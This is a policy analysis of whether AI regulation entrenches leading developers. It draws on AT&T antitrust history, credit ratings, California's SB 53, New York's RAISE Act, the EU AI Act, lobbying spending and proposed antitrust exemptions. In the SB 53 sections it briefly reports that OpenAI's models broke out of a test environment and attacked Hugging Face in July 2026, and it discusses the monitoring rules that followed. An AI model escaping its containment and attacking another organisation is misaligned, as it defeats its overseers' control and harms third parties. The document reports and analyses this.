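In 1949 the government sued AT&T again, to separate it from Western Electric, the subsidiary that made its equipment. The Defense Department relied on AT&T for military work and argued for keeping the company whole. Under the settlement of January 1956, AT&T kept Western Electric and its telephone monopoly, but had to stay out of unregulated businesses, including computers, and let American companies use nearly 8,000 existing patents for free.

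*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) compared how often later inventors cited Bell's patents and similar patents owned by other companies. Citations of Bell's patents rose after the decree, by 17 per cent over five years in an early version of the study, and young and small companies accounted for most of the increase. But the entire increase came from outside telecommunications. A new maker of telephone equipment could now use Bell's inventions, but it still had hardly anyone to sell to, because Bell bought from Western Electric. The decree therefore reduced Bell's control over technology but barely affected its control of the telephone market.

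Competition in telephones began when regulators allowed it. In 1968 the FCC let customers attach other companies' devices to the network, and in 1969 it permitted a small company called MCI to build a microwave link between Chicago and St Louis. The Justice Department sued AT&T again in 1974, accusing it of obstructing such competitors. AT&T replied that the FCC already supervised its conduct, so antitrust law did not apply. The court rejected this defence, but the case illustrates another way regulation may protect a company, by giving it an argument against antitrust suits.

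AT&T settled the US government's antitrust suit in 1982. On 1 January 1984 it gave up its 22 local telephone companies, which became seven independent regional companies, and in exchange it was allowed to enter the computer business. Its share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90 per cent in 1984 to just over half in 1995. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) found that American patenting in telecommunications increased after the break-up, mainly because of companies unrelated to Bell. The regional companies kept their local monopolies for longer and later began to merge. One of them bought AT&T in 2005 and took its name.

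For seventy years Bell accepted limits on its prices, purchases and lines of business without losing its monopoly. Its position weakened when officials let competitors connect to the network and a court split the company. However, cheaper microwave equipment would have attracted competitors in any case, and nobody can know how Bell would have fared without regulation.

### Rules for the largest platforms

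The EU has since tried to restrict dominant technology companies without burdening their competitors. Its Digital Markets Act imposes duties only on very large platforms, which have had to comply since March 2024. Google, for example, may not favour its own services in search results. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million for violating the act.

Early evidence suggests that such duties may not be enough to make customers leave. To comply with the act, Google removed the direct link to Google Maps from its European search pages. *Is Competition Only One Click Away?* (Pape and Rossi, 2024) found that Europeans responded by searching for Google Maps by name, while other map services gained little. Google lost some freedom to promote its own product but kept nearly all of its users. This was a small change to one service, however, and the act's other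 duties might do more.

### Credit ratings that count in law

Credit rating agencies gained market power because the government wrote their ratings into its rules. These agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ruled that brokers could hold less capital against highly rated bonds, but only if the rating came from an agency it recognised. The SEC first recognised Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, and never adopted clear criteria by which others could qualify. It later recognised a few more, but mergers left only the original three by the end of 2000.

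The law professor Frank Partnoy argued in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (1999) that credit rating agencies were selling "regulatory licenses". In his view, borrowers would pay for a high rating even if it told investors nothing new, because regulated investors could then buy their bonds more easily. An agency could therefore prosper without being accurate. The usual alternative view is that agencies depend on their reputation and would lose business if their ratings were poor. In 2001, the major agencies rated the energy company Enron a safe investment until four days before it went bankrupt.

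Kisgen and Strahan tested Partnoy's theory in *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?* (2010). The SEC recognised a fourth agency, the Canadian firm DBRS, in February 2003. Investors already knew DBRS's ratings, but the ratings now counted in law. Borrowers that DBRS rated one notch higher than the other agencies did could then borrow at an interest rate 0.39 percentage points lower. At least part of a rating's value therefore came from its legal status.

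Congress made it easier for new credit rating agencies to qualify in 2006, and in 2010 it told regulators to remove references to ratings from their rules. The three largest agencies still account for about 95 per cent of outstanding ratings from recognised agencies. Their reputations may be better than Partnoy thought, or they may have kept an advantage that the earlier rules gave them. The same could happen in AI if hospitals could use only models with an approved safety certificate. Whoever issued the certificates would have a protected business, and the first developers to obtain one might keep their customers long after others had qualified.

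### What market shares leave out

Most of these studies measure entry, prices, profits or market share, which reveal little about a firm's influence over officials. In the early 1950s, for example, the Defense Department supported Bell because it needed the company's engineers. That support helped Bell avoid being broken up for another three decades, but it would not have shown up in data on telephone subscriptions.

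The cases of cement, apps and Bell are even weaker evidence about control of a dangerous capability. Cement makers and app developers had no such capability, and the government could safely open Bell's patents to every American company. Sharing an AI model that can find weaknesses in encryption that widely would be reckless. Access to Bell's technology helped small firms after 1956, but for some AI models lawmakers may have to choose between increasing competition and limiting how many people can do serious harm.

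The effects on cement and drugs may also be larger than those of a typical regulation, because economists have good reason to study rules that they expect to have changed an industry. Goldschlag and Tabarrok avoided this problem by including many industries, but they had to give up detail about what each rule required.

### What a study of AI would need

A study of the American state laws would need data on the AI market from before they take effect. Johnson and colleagues had only one set of scans from before the GDPR's deadline, so they could not measure the trend before it. Researchers have only a few weeks to collect that data before the New York and Illinois laws take effect, and about another year before the Illinois audits begin.

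There are too few frontier developers for reliable statistics, but they have thousands of business customers, just as Google's advertising platform had thousands of websites. Researchers could ask a large sample of these customers every month which AI models they pay for. If firms that had been using both a leading developer and a smaller one mostly dropped the smaller one after a legal duty took effect, the law probably helped the leader. The survey should also ask why they switched. If the smaller developer had raised its price, that would suggest compliance costs were the cause, while a fear of lawsuits would suggest that customers trusted the leader more.

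A fair comparison would be harder to find because the state laws affect models that developers sell across the country. Customers in Texas would feel the effects too, much as websites outside Europe reacted to the GDPR. The laws' different starting dates would help a little. Researchers would also need to record anything else that changed the market around the same time, as Google's removal of old apps did in 2018.

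Firms that never enter a market leave the least evidence. The survey of German app developers suggests that researchers could find them by asking engineers and investors which projects they abandoned and why. The answers would be more reliable if researchers asked before anyone knew which projects a new law would affect.

To measure influence, researchers could compare successive drafts of a rule with what each company asked for, and record whom officials consulted between drafts. To measure control of a capability, they would need to know how far a developer's best internal model is ahead of anything its competitors can build or buy. Only the developers can measure that now, and a regulator would probably have to require them to report it.

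## Who has shaped AI rules, and what they obtained

For several AI laws, researchers can already compare what companies asked for with what legislators did. A company may lobby to weaken a rule, to shape a rule that will bind it, or to stop another government from making rules. Only a company that wants a binding rule can be using regulation to protect itself from rivals, as Sacks alleges. A company that weakens or blocks a rule keeps its own freedom, but its smaller competitors usually keep theirs too.

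### A count of newspaper articles

Birhane and colleagues tried to catalogue the ways in which AI companies influence regulation. Seven experts met weekly for more than ten months to discuss news reports on the subject. From those discussions and from research on the tobacco, oil and drug industries, they drew up a list of 27 mechanisms in five categories:

- direct influence on policy, such as lobbying and political donations
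- conflicts of interest, such as officials who move to jobs in the industry
- pressure on other companies
- evasion of the law
- influence over research and public debate.

They then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. They drew 25 at random from the group's own collection. The other 75 were Reuters articles from the months around the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits, between late 2023 and early 2025. Two people read each article separately. They marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles and had none in common in 35, then settled their differences by discussion.

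The final count was 249 instances. The most common category was influence over research and debate, followed by evasion of the law. Most of the evasion involved companies ignoring privacy, copyright, antitrust or labour laws, or interpreting them in contentious ways.

These figures do not reliably show how often each mechanism occurs. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles from the group's own collection but in only 3 per cent of those from Reuters. The group had collected articles because they were about capture, whereas Reuters was mostly covering public events. Private meetings that reporters do not hear about are not counted. The average Reuters article contained about two mechanisms around the earlier events and about three around the Paris summit of February 2025, which could mean that companies exerted more influence or that reporters paid more attention to that influence.

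Press coverage also cannot show whether influence worked. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much capture occurs or whether any mechanism changed a rule. Some of their mechanisms, such as hyping a technology or sponsoring a conference, may never affect a rule. Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture requires a shift in policy, so most of the 249 instances are at best evidence of attempted capture.

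### Interviews, hearings and public comments

Interviews can reveal some of what newspapers miss. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with policy experts, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. In 15 interviews, the experts named agenda-setting, or affecting which questions officials consider, as an important channel of company influence. Direct advocacy came up in 13 and influence over academic research in 10.

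Most of these experts feared that the industry would obtain weak rules or none. Only three interviews touched on companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those experts doubted that it was happening. One thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars. The other said developers were not yet seeking protection because they had not commercialised their products. They have since done so.

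Most interviewees did not think the industry had captured American policy, but they spoke in early 2024, before any state had a frontier-model law. They also named 14 goals for AI regulation, so anyone who alleges capture has to say which of them the public interest requires.

Senate hearings give some support to the experts' concern about agenda-setting. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024 and found that the 21 witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. However, senators may have invited them as much to question them as to get their advice.

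A company can also gain influence by overwhelming officials with technical material, which scholars call information capture. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of it in comments that federal agencies received on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. They removed short comments and mass campaigns, which left 2,664 comments. In comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses.

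Over half of commenters' citations to their own work came from 38 organisations, only 10 of which were businesses. So companies do not seem to be overwhelming agencies with evidence, at least in public comments. Citation counts could still miss what makes a developer influential, because a company can describe an unpublished test of its own model without citing anything.

Tran and colleagues could not measure the comments' effect because many of the proposals had not led to a regulation. They cite a study of 854 federal rules, which found that when agencies referred to comments, they left the binding text unchanged about two thirds of the time. Following individual laws from draft to signature shows more about what companies obtained.

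### California's veto and the milder law that followed

SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training a frontier model and to hire outside auditors. It would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, and legislators made several of them, including a limit on the attorney general's power to sue before a model had caused harm. Anthropic then decided that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported the bill.

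OpenAI argued that Congress should deal with the subject. In a statement reproduced by Longterm Wiki, Wiener replied that Congress had not done so and that OpenAI had repeatedly promised to carry out the safety tests in his bill.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, as its opponents wanted, but he did not adopt OpenAI's argument. In his veto message, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) reprints, he rejected the view that California had no role. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. The companies may have persuaded him in private, but his message doesn't show it.

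Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on their report of June 2025. The bill grew stronger at first. That summer the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added more of the experts' recommendations. In early September, shortly before the final votes, legislators cut it back:

| | Before the cuts | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Not required |
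| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | No |
| Risk assessments of models used internally | Subject to public disclosure | Confidential summary to a state office |
| Who can change which developers the law covers | Attorney general | Legislature, with yearly advice from a state department |

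According to the committee's analysis, legislators narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

The largest developers benefited from most of these cuts. Under SB 1047, the penalty for a first offence could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or $140 million for the $1.4 billion training run estimated earlier. But the higher revenue threshold helped companies with sales between $100 million and $500 million, which are among the most likely to challenge the leaders. A law designed to protect the leaders would have kept these companies under the full set of duties.

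Legislators also narrowed the incidents that developers must report, mostly to those that cause harm. A loss of control over a model, for example, counts only if it kills or injures someone. Within a year, in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. SB 53 therefore probably did not require a report, unless the attack counted as a model deceiving its developer in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe.

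OpenAI is missing from the official list of SB 53's supporters and opponents, but Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company lobbied against the bill. In August 2025, its head of global affairs wrote to Newsom asking California to treat a developer as compliant if it signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). OpenAI was already working with the agency and had just announced that it would sign the code. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* described the idea as a "free pass" to ignore California's rules.

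OpenAI obtained only a small part of this, since SB 53 accepts an equivalent federal standard but not a signature on the European code. Lehane also asked California to exempt small developers from rules that large companies could bear more easily, which a company trying to burden its smaller rivals would not have done.

### New York follows California

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The bill set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and banned releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Technology trade groups lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul against it. She negotiated changes with legislators and signed the act in December.

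The amended act dropped the ban, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and adopted much of California's text. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with California's usual 15 days, and created an office to oversee developers. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result. A developer that already complied with California's SB 53 would have few new duties in New York, so the leading companies avoided both the stricter limits and most of the cost of complying with a second set of rules.

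### Europe's act, its code and the delays

In 2022 OpenAI told European officials that its general-purpose systems should not automatically count as high-risk under the AI Act. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the separate duties proposed for developers of such systems with voluntary codes. The final act does not automatically classify the systems as high-risk, but it does impose those duties on their developers.

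Mistral, a French challenger to the leading American developers, helped weaken the rules, and two of Wei and colleagues' interviewees mentioned its role. Cédric O, a former French minister with a stake in the company, lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it. Legislators kept binding duties for general-purpose models but lightened them for most models that developers release openly, as Mistral did with several of its own.

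The act left many details to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted after consulting developers and others. OpenAI lobbied the European Commission to weaken the code before agreeing to sign it, according to PYMNTS. Birhane and colleagues cite criticism that the drafters weakened the code at each stage until its protections for human rights became optional. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the finished code in 2025. Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, though the act itself still binds both companies.

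If Newsom had accepted Lehane's proposal, signing this code would have exempted OpenAI from SB 53. Meta would have had to obey California's law or reach an agreement with a federal agency. The proposal could therefore have disadvantaged a large rival, but it would have done so by reducing OpenAI's duties.

In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Mistral and Airbus, asked for a two-year pause in applying the AI Act. That November the Commission proposed postponing the duties on high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit decisions, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The delay would mainly benefit companies that sell or use AI for those purposes. Frontier developers would gain less because the duties on general-purpose models had already taken effect.

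### Stopping the states

Some developers have also asked the federal government to restrain the states. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from the hundreds of state AI bills. In May the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Amodei publicly opposed the moratorium, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

PYMNTS connects this defeat with OpenAI's letter to Newsom a month later. After failing to get a single national framework, the company turned to California as a quicker way to make state rules uniform. In a statement accompanying the letter, OpenAI (2025) warned that a "patchwork of state rules" could slow innovation without improving safety.

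In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot repeal state laws, so the order is not a ban on state regulation, as Birhane and colleagues describe it. Congress has not preempted these laws either. Lobbying to override state laws has therefore obtained much less than lobbying to weaken individual bills.

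Preemption could loosen the limits on developers even if Congress passed a safety law at the same time. If Congress made California's SB 53 the national standard and displaced all stricter state laws, Illinois would lose its audit requirement. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, opposed this use of SB 53. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes the conclusion of Newsom's own experts that "transparency alone is insufficient".

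The leaders would gain from this because fewer governments could restrict them. It would not protect them from smaller rivals, which might even benefit from a single standard.

### Where the money went

Official disclosures show a rapid increase in lobbying. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which the number of federal lobbyists working on AI rose by 120 per cent in 2023, and industry had hired 85 per cent of them. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying that year, $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic reported $280,000, $720,000 and about $3.1 million for the same three years. Meta reported more than $26 million for 2025, but much of that was for issues other than AI. The federal forms list the topics and bills a company lobbied on, but not what it asked for.

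Much larger sums went into the 2026 elections. A political committee called Leading the Future campaigned for candidates who favoured light, uniform national rules. Its federal filings for 2025 show about $25 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and another $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. The couple's contribution was about eight times what OpenAI spent on federal lobbying that year. The committee's first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress.

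Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards. The figure comes from Anthropic's announcement, because groups of this type generally do not have to name their donors.

The leading developers were therefore partly paying to defeat one another's policies. Olson argued that small groups organise easily, but he assumed that their members want the same thing. The developers' chief executives all called for limits on 30 November 2026, but for most of the previous two years they had disagreed about whether states should regulate AI at all.

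### Companies that asked to be bound

Anthropic's support for SB 53 is the clearest case of a leading developer seeking a binding rule. In a letter to legislators, the company said the bill would "formalize practices" that it and other frontier companies already followed. It argued that without a law, competition could tempt developers to cut back on safety and disclosure. Maginative's *Anthropic backs California’s New AI safety Bill, SB 53* reports that the company also wanted more detailed testing requirements, which legislators did not add.

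A law that requires what a company already does can raise costs for its rivals alone, as in Salop and Scheffman's example of a product standard. A former congressional staffer interviewed by Wei and colleagues suspected large companies of wanting such laws for that reason. But in its letter, Anthropic praised SB 53's exemptions for smaller companies. If the law raised any company's costs, it probably raised those of large rivals that published less about safety.

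The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and another trade association opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it. They wanted the bill to cover models according to their risk, regardless of the developer's size, which would have burdened small developers. They cited DeepSeek, a small Chinese company with an influential model. Legislators kept the revenue threshold. The groups also wanted lighter penalties and more time to correct violations, so protecting large firms from competition was probably not their main purpose.

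OpenAI changed its position on SB 53 after the attack on Hugging Face. On 21 August 2026 it asked California to require developers to strengthen their cybersecurity and to monitor frontier models during training and testing. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI had already introduced such safeguards, at "great cost and delays to frontier research". An executive at a company that sells AI control systems told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a legal requirement could create a "moat" against newer companies, but that the protections might be necessary.

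This fits the theory of protection better than anything else in SB 53's history, since OpenAI would be making rivals pay for something it had already bought. Much would depend on which rivals had to pay. If the new duties applied only above $500 million in revenue, they would fall on companies such as Google and Meta. They would affect start-ups only if California extended them to smaller developers.

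The request was also narrow. It would require developers to watch for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. That closely matches the attack on Hugging Face but leaves out many other dangers. OpenAI made the request ten days before California's legislative session ended, so it won public credit for a rule that had little chance of binding it in 2026.

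OpenAI has supported at least one other binding law. Its letter to Newsom, *Senate Bill 1119* (2026), backed a California bill on children's use of companion chatbots and said the bill built on safety measures the company had long supported.

### SB 53 and the standard of proof

The September 2025 cuts to SB 53 are a good test of Carpenter and Moss's standard because the legislature published a list of the cuts and a reason for them. The standard first requires an account of the public interest that evidence could overturn. Newsom's experts provided one when they recommended independent evaluation of developers' safety practices. However, they also cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size, so their report does not support every part of the earlier bill.

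Policy must also have moved away from that account and towards what the industry wanted. Deleting the audits meets this condition if companies wanted them gone. The smaller fines were certainly closer to what business groups wanted. Those groups thanked Wiener for improving the bill but complained that even $1 million was excessive. The higher revenue threshold is harder to classify because it helped mid-sized developers but went against what the business groups had asked for.

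The evidence is weakest on whether the industry intended and caused the change. The committee's statement that legislators were addressing opponents' concerns is unusually direct, and the opponents were mostly business groups. But the statement does not identify who asked for each cut. The groups' letter in the analysis was written after the cuts, so it cannot show who wanted the audits removed. Newsom had vetoed Wiener's previous bill, and his office could have insisted on a weaker one without prompting from any company.

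The available evidence therefore makes a plausible but incomplete case that industry weakened the bill. That charge is close to Pritzker's complaint about federal policy and the opposite of Sacks's. Even if it is true, the capture was probably weak in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because the law still created disclosure duties that California had lacked. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, valued the law mainly for the evidence its disclosures would generate for later rules.

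The most useful missing records are the messages and draft amendments that passed between lobbyists, Wiener's staff and the governor's office in August and September 2025. If a company sent in wording that deleted the audits and the same wording appeared in the bill, the case that companies obtained the deletion would be much stronger. If Newsom's staff demanded the deletion before any company did, that case would largely fail. Hochul's negotiations over the RAISE Act and companies' comments on each draft of the European code could be checked the same way.

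Sacks's charge needs different evidence. A company may estimate what a rule will cost it before supporting the rule, and investigators would need to know whether it also estimated the cost to its rivals. If OpenAI had calculated in August 2026 how many smaller developers could not afford continuous monitoring, that would be strong evidence that it intended to exclude them. Companies rarely release such estimates, so they would probably become public only through a lawsuit, a legislative investigation or a leak.

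## Which kinds of AI rule favour large developers

The largest American developers all said in 2026 that they wanted some kind of AI policy, but they asked for different rules. Whether a rule would protect them depends on who pays, who is exempt, who makes the decisions and who can no longer enter the market.

### What five companies asked for

*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the policy statements of five developers. Microsoft's position comes from a paper it published in 2023, so it may be out of date.

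| Company | Before release | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency tests models and can block them | Assessors assigned at random |
| OpenAI | An existing federal centre does the testing; no position on blocking | Independent audits in every state law |
| Google | Developers certify their own models to an industry-funded body | Yearly audits by established audit firms |
| Microsoft (2023) | A regulator licenses models, and the data centres that train them | Testing as part of the licence |
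| Meta | No review | None mentioned |

In July the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had seemed closer together. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all three wanted independent testing of frontier models before release and differed mainly over how much power the government should have. Google's plan for self-certification appears looser than independent testing.

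Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that delaying a release "even by a month" could cause the United States to lose its lead. He wants companies to give the government partly trained models and lend it technical staff while training continues. Meta could spare the staff, but a start-up with 40 engineers could hardly do so. Meta's staff would also get to know the officials, who would gain no power to stop a release.

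### Disclosure, testing and liability

Disclosure rules are unlikely to keep anyone out of the market. Writing a safety framework costs little compared with training a frontier model, and a newcomer can copy much of it from the frameworks its competitors publish.

Outside testing costs more, and its effect depends on who picks the tester. Suppose five firms test models and one is lenient. If developers can choose, they may all hire the lenient one, whereas random assignment gives each developer a one-in-five chance of getting it. Google's auditors would at first check mainly whether a company had followed its own process, so a developer with a weak process could pass. Relying on established audit firms could also shut out newer testing organisations, much as official recognition protected the big credit rating agencies.

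Liability rules don't require developers to get permission, and they fall hardest on companies with a lot to lose. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 billion of damage, a large developer faces an expected cost of $10 million. A start-up with $50 million in assets can lose no more than that, so its expected cost is $500,000 and it has much less reason to be careful. Lawmakers could require developers to carry insurance, but insurers would probably charge more to a company with no track record, which would make the requirement a barrier to entry.

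Proving a claim is also hard. In October 2025, the European Commission withdrew a proposal that would have made it easier, as Burnat and Davidson (2026) point out in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*. The EU's revised product liability directive covers software and does not require proof of fault, but claimants must still prove that the product was defective and caused the damage.

### Permission before release

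Sacks's main objection to licensing is delay. He called the idea "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences, and predicted long queues that would handicap the United States against China, according to Fortune (2026).

The wait for a licence would depend on how many models needed one. An agency that could examine two models a month would keep up if five companies each released four a year. If the law covered 500 models a year, the agency would end its first year with a backlog of almost 20 years. A leading developer could sell its previous model while it waited, but a start-up might have nothing to sell.

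Microsoft's 2023 proposal would also have required licences for the data centres used to train powerful models. Microsoft rents out data centres, so it could have gained customers from any competitor that failed to get a licence.

Google describes its plan as certification, in contrast to a government power to block models at officials' discretion. Fixed criteria give officials less room to favour a company they like, but may also prevent them from stopping a danger the criteria don't list.

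### An industry-funded supervisor

Google has proposed a Federal AI Regulation Organization (FARO), which the government would supervise and the industry would fund. If FARO needed $100 million a year and charged 20 developers equally, each would owe $5 million, a small expense for a leading company but a large one for a start-up. Charging in proportion to revenue would spare the start-ups, but a few leading companies would then supply nearly all of FARO's budget and might expect influence in return.

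Developers would have to certify any "significantly more capable" model to FARO before releasing it. If that means more capable than the developer's own last model, a start-up that is catching up quickly would have to certify often. If it means more capable than anything on the market, the duty would fall almost entirely on the leading developers.

### A wait between models

Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would probably do the least to protect a leader. Suppose the leader produces a new generation of models every six months and a follower every twelve, and that a 90-day wait adds its full length to both cycles. The leader drops from 2 generations a year to about 1.3, and the follower from 1 to 0.8. The gap between them still grows, but about half as fast. If the law exempted the follower, the gap would grow even more slowly.

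The real effect would be smaller, because developers could continue their research with older models during the wait. They could also sell the new model, so they would lose little revenue.

### The antitrust exemption

Amodei's September plan also calls for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. American antitrust law makes such agreements risky. Under the Sherman Act of 1890, courts are especially hostile to competitors who agree to limit output, and good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a society of engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe construction.

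Karpf reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably to Amodei's plan. Within about a week, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of illegally coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming their paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). AI companies have since asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

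*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) makes the fullest case for changing antitrust law. Felstead argues that the possibility of an antitrust case can deter companies from useful cooperation, even if they would win. His examples include testing one another's models, reporting accidents and near misses, pooling computing power for safety research, and pausing together if models cross an agreed danger level. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), he warns that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause.

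Developers already cooperate in many of the ways Felstead lists. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, agreed to share safety information. Unlike these, a joint pause limits what customers can buy, so it is the strongest reason both to grant an exemption and to refuse one.

In the Washington Monthly, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and propose another way to structure safety talks until Washington provides better leadership (*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubts that companies are sincere when they request safety rules and an antitrust exemption together (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The law professor Zephyr Teachout argues that immunity for collusion, a regulator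 only for AI and preemption of state laws would all remove AI from the reach of ordinary law (The Capitol Forum, *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law*, 2026).

Companies could consistently make both of the requests that Ferguson contrasts, because Congress may take years to pass a safety law and they could use an antitrust exemption until then. But an exemption is a poor substitute for a law. A company that obeys a compulsory waiting period is not making an agreement with its competitors, so it needs no exemption. Competitors may also lobby together for such a law, because the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying since 1961. Unlike a law, an exemption would let the companies choose the terms themselves. They might then keep their shared research and computing power from start-ups that had no part in the talks.

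Narrower changes could address much of Felstead's concern. Under a 1984 statute, companies that notify the government of a joint research venture risk paying only actual damages, rather than triple damages, if they lose an antitrust case. The antitrust agencies also had guidelines on cooperation between competitors until they withdrew them in 2024. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether existing law can already recognise genuine, narrowly tailored safety cooperation. New guidelines could settle that question for testing and incident reports without letting companies agree to slow down.

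### Where California and Europe draw the line

California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a company that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and a large frontier developer as one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, regardless of the developer's revenue.

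| | Leading company | Start-up | Open-weight publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 10²⁷ operations | 2 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| Yearly revenue | $20 billion | $200 million | $50 million |
| Duties under SB 53 | All | Some | None |
| Systemic-risk duties under the AI Act | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In California the start-up would have to publish a short report with each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents and follow the whistleblower rules. It would not have to publish a safety framework, and the act's civil penalties apply only to large developers.

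In Europe, all three companies would have to evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A company can try to persuade the Commission that its model is not that dangerous, but this takes time and legal work. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. For the open-weight publisher, €15 million would be roughly a third of its yearly revenue.

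A company whose revenue passes California's $500 million threshold takes on the full duties the following year. Suppose they cost $5 million a year and the company keeps 20 cents of profit from each extra dollar of sales. It would need $25 million in extra sales to cover the cost, so a company expecting $510 million would earn more by stopping at $500 million. But a company growing by 50 per cent a year would get from $500 million to $525 million in about six weeks. The threshold is more likely to hold back slow-growing companies, or to discourage a start-up from selling itself to a large company.

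Cheaper computing affects the two laws differently. If the cost of an operation halves every two years, then on the earlier estimates the cost of a run of 10²⁵ operations would fall from $14 million to less than $1 million after eight years, and the cost of one of 10²⁶ would fall from $140 million to about $9 million. Many small companies would then face Europe's heaviest duties on general-purpose models unless the Commission used its power to raise the threshold. In California they would face only the lighter duties.

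Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a measure that would move with the frontier. It is meant for models that developers use internally, and multiplies three numbers:

risk score = training computation × autonomy × reach.

Autonomy and reach are each scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is the level of the industry's most autonomous or most widely deployed system. A model with a tenth of the leader's computation, half its autonomy and a twentieth of its reach would score 1/400 as high as the leader. But officials would have to use judgment to rate autonomy and reach, whereas measuring computation by counting operations at least looks objective.

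### Models that anyone can download

Critics quoted in *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls* (Hallas, 2026) say the push for safety rules is meant to sideline American companies that favour open models. A rule's design matters more here than its cost. An open-weight publisher can have a model tested before release as easily as any other developer, but once people have downloaded the weights, it cannot withdraw them or monitor their use. Amodei's June proposal would let the government reverse a release, which an open-weight publisher could not do. The publisher could also face lawsuits over the conduct of users who had paid it nothing.

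The AI Act exempts publishers of open models from most of its technical documentation requirements, but they still have to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption ends when a model counts as a systemic risk, which is also when an open model becomes powerful enough to compete with the leaders.

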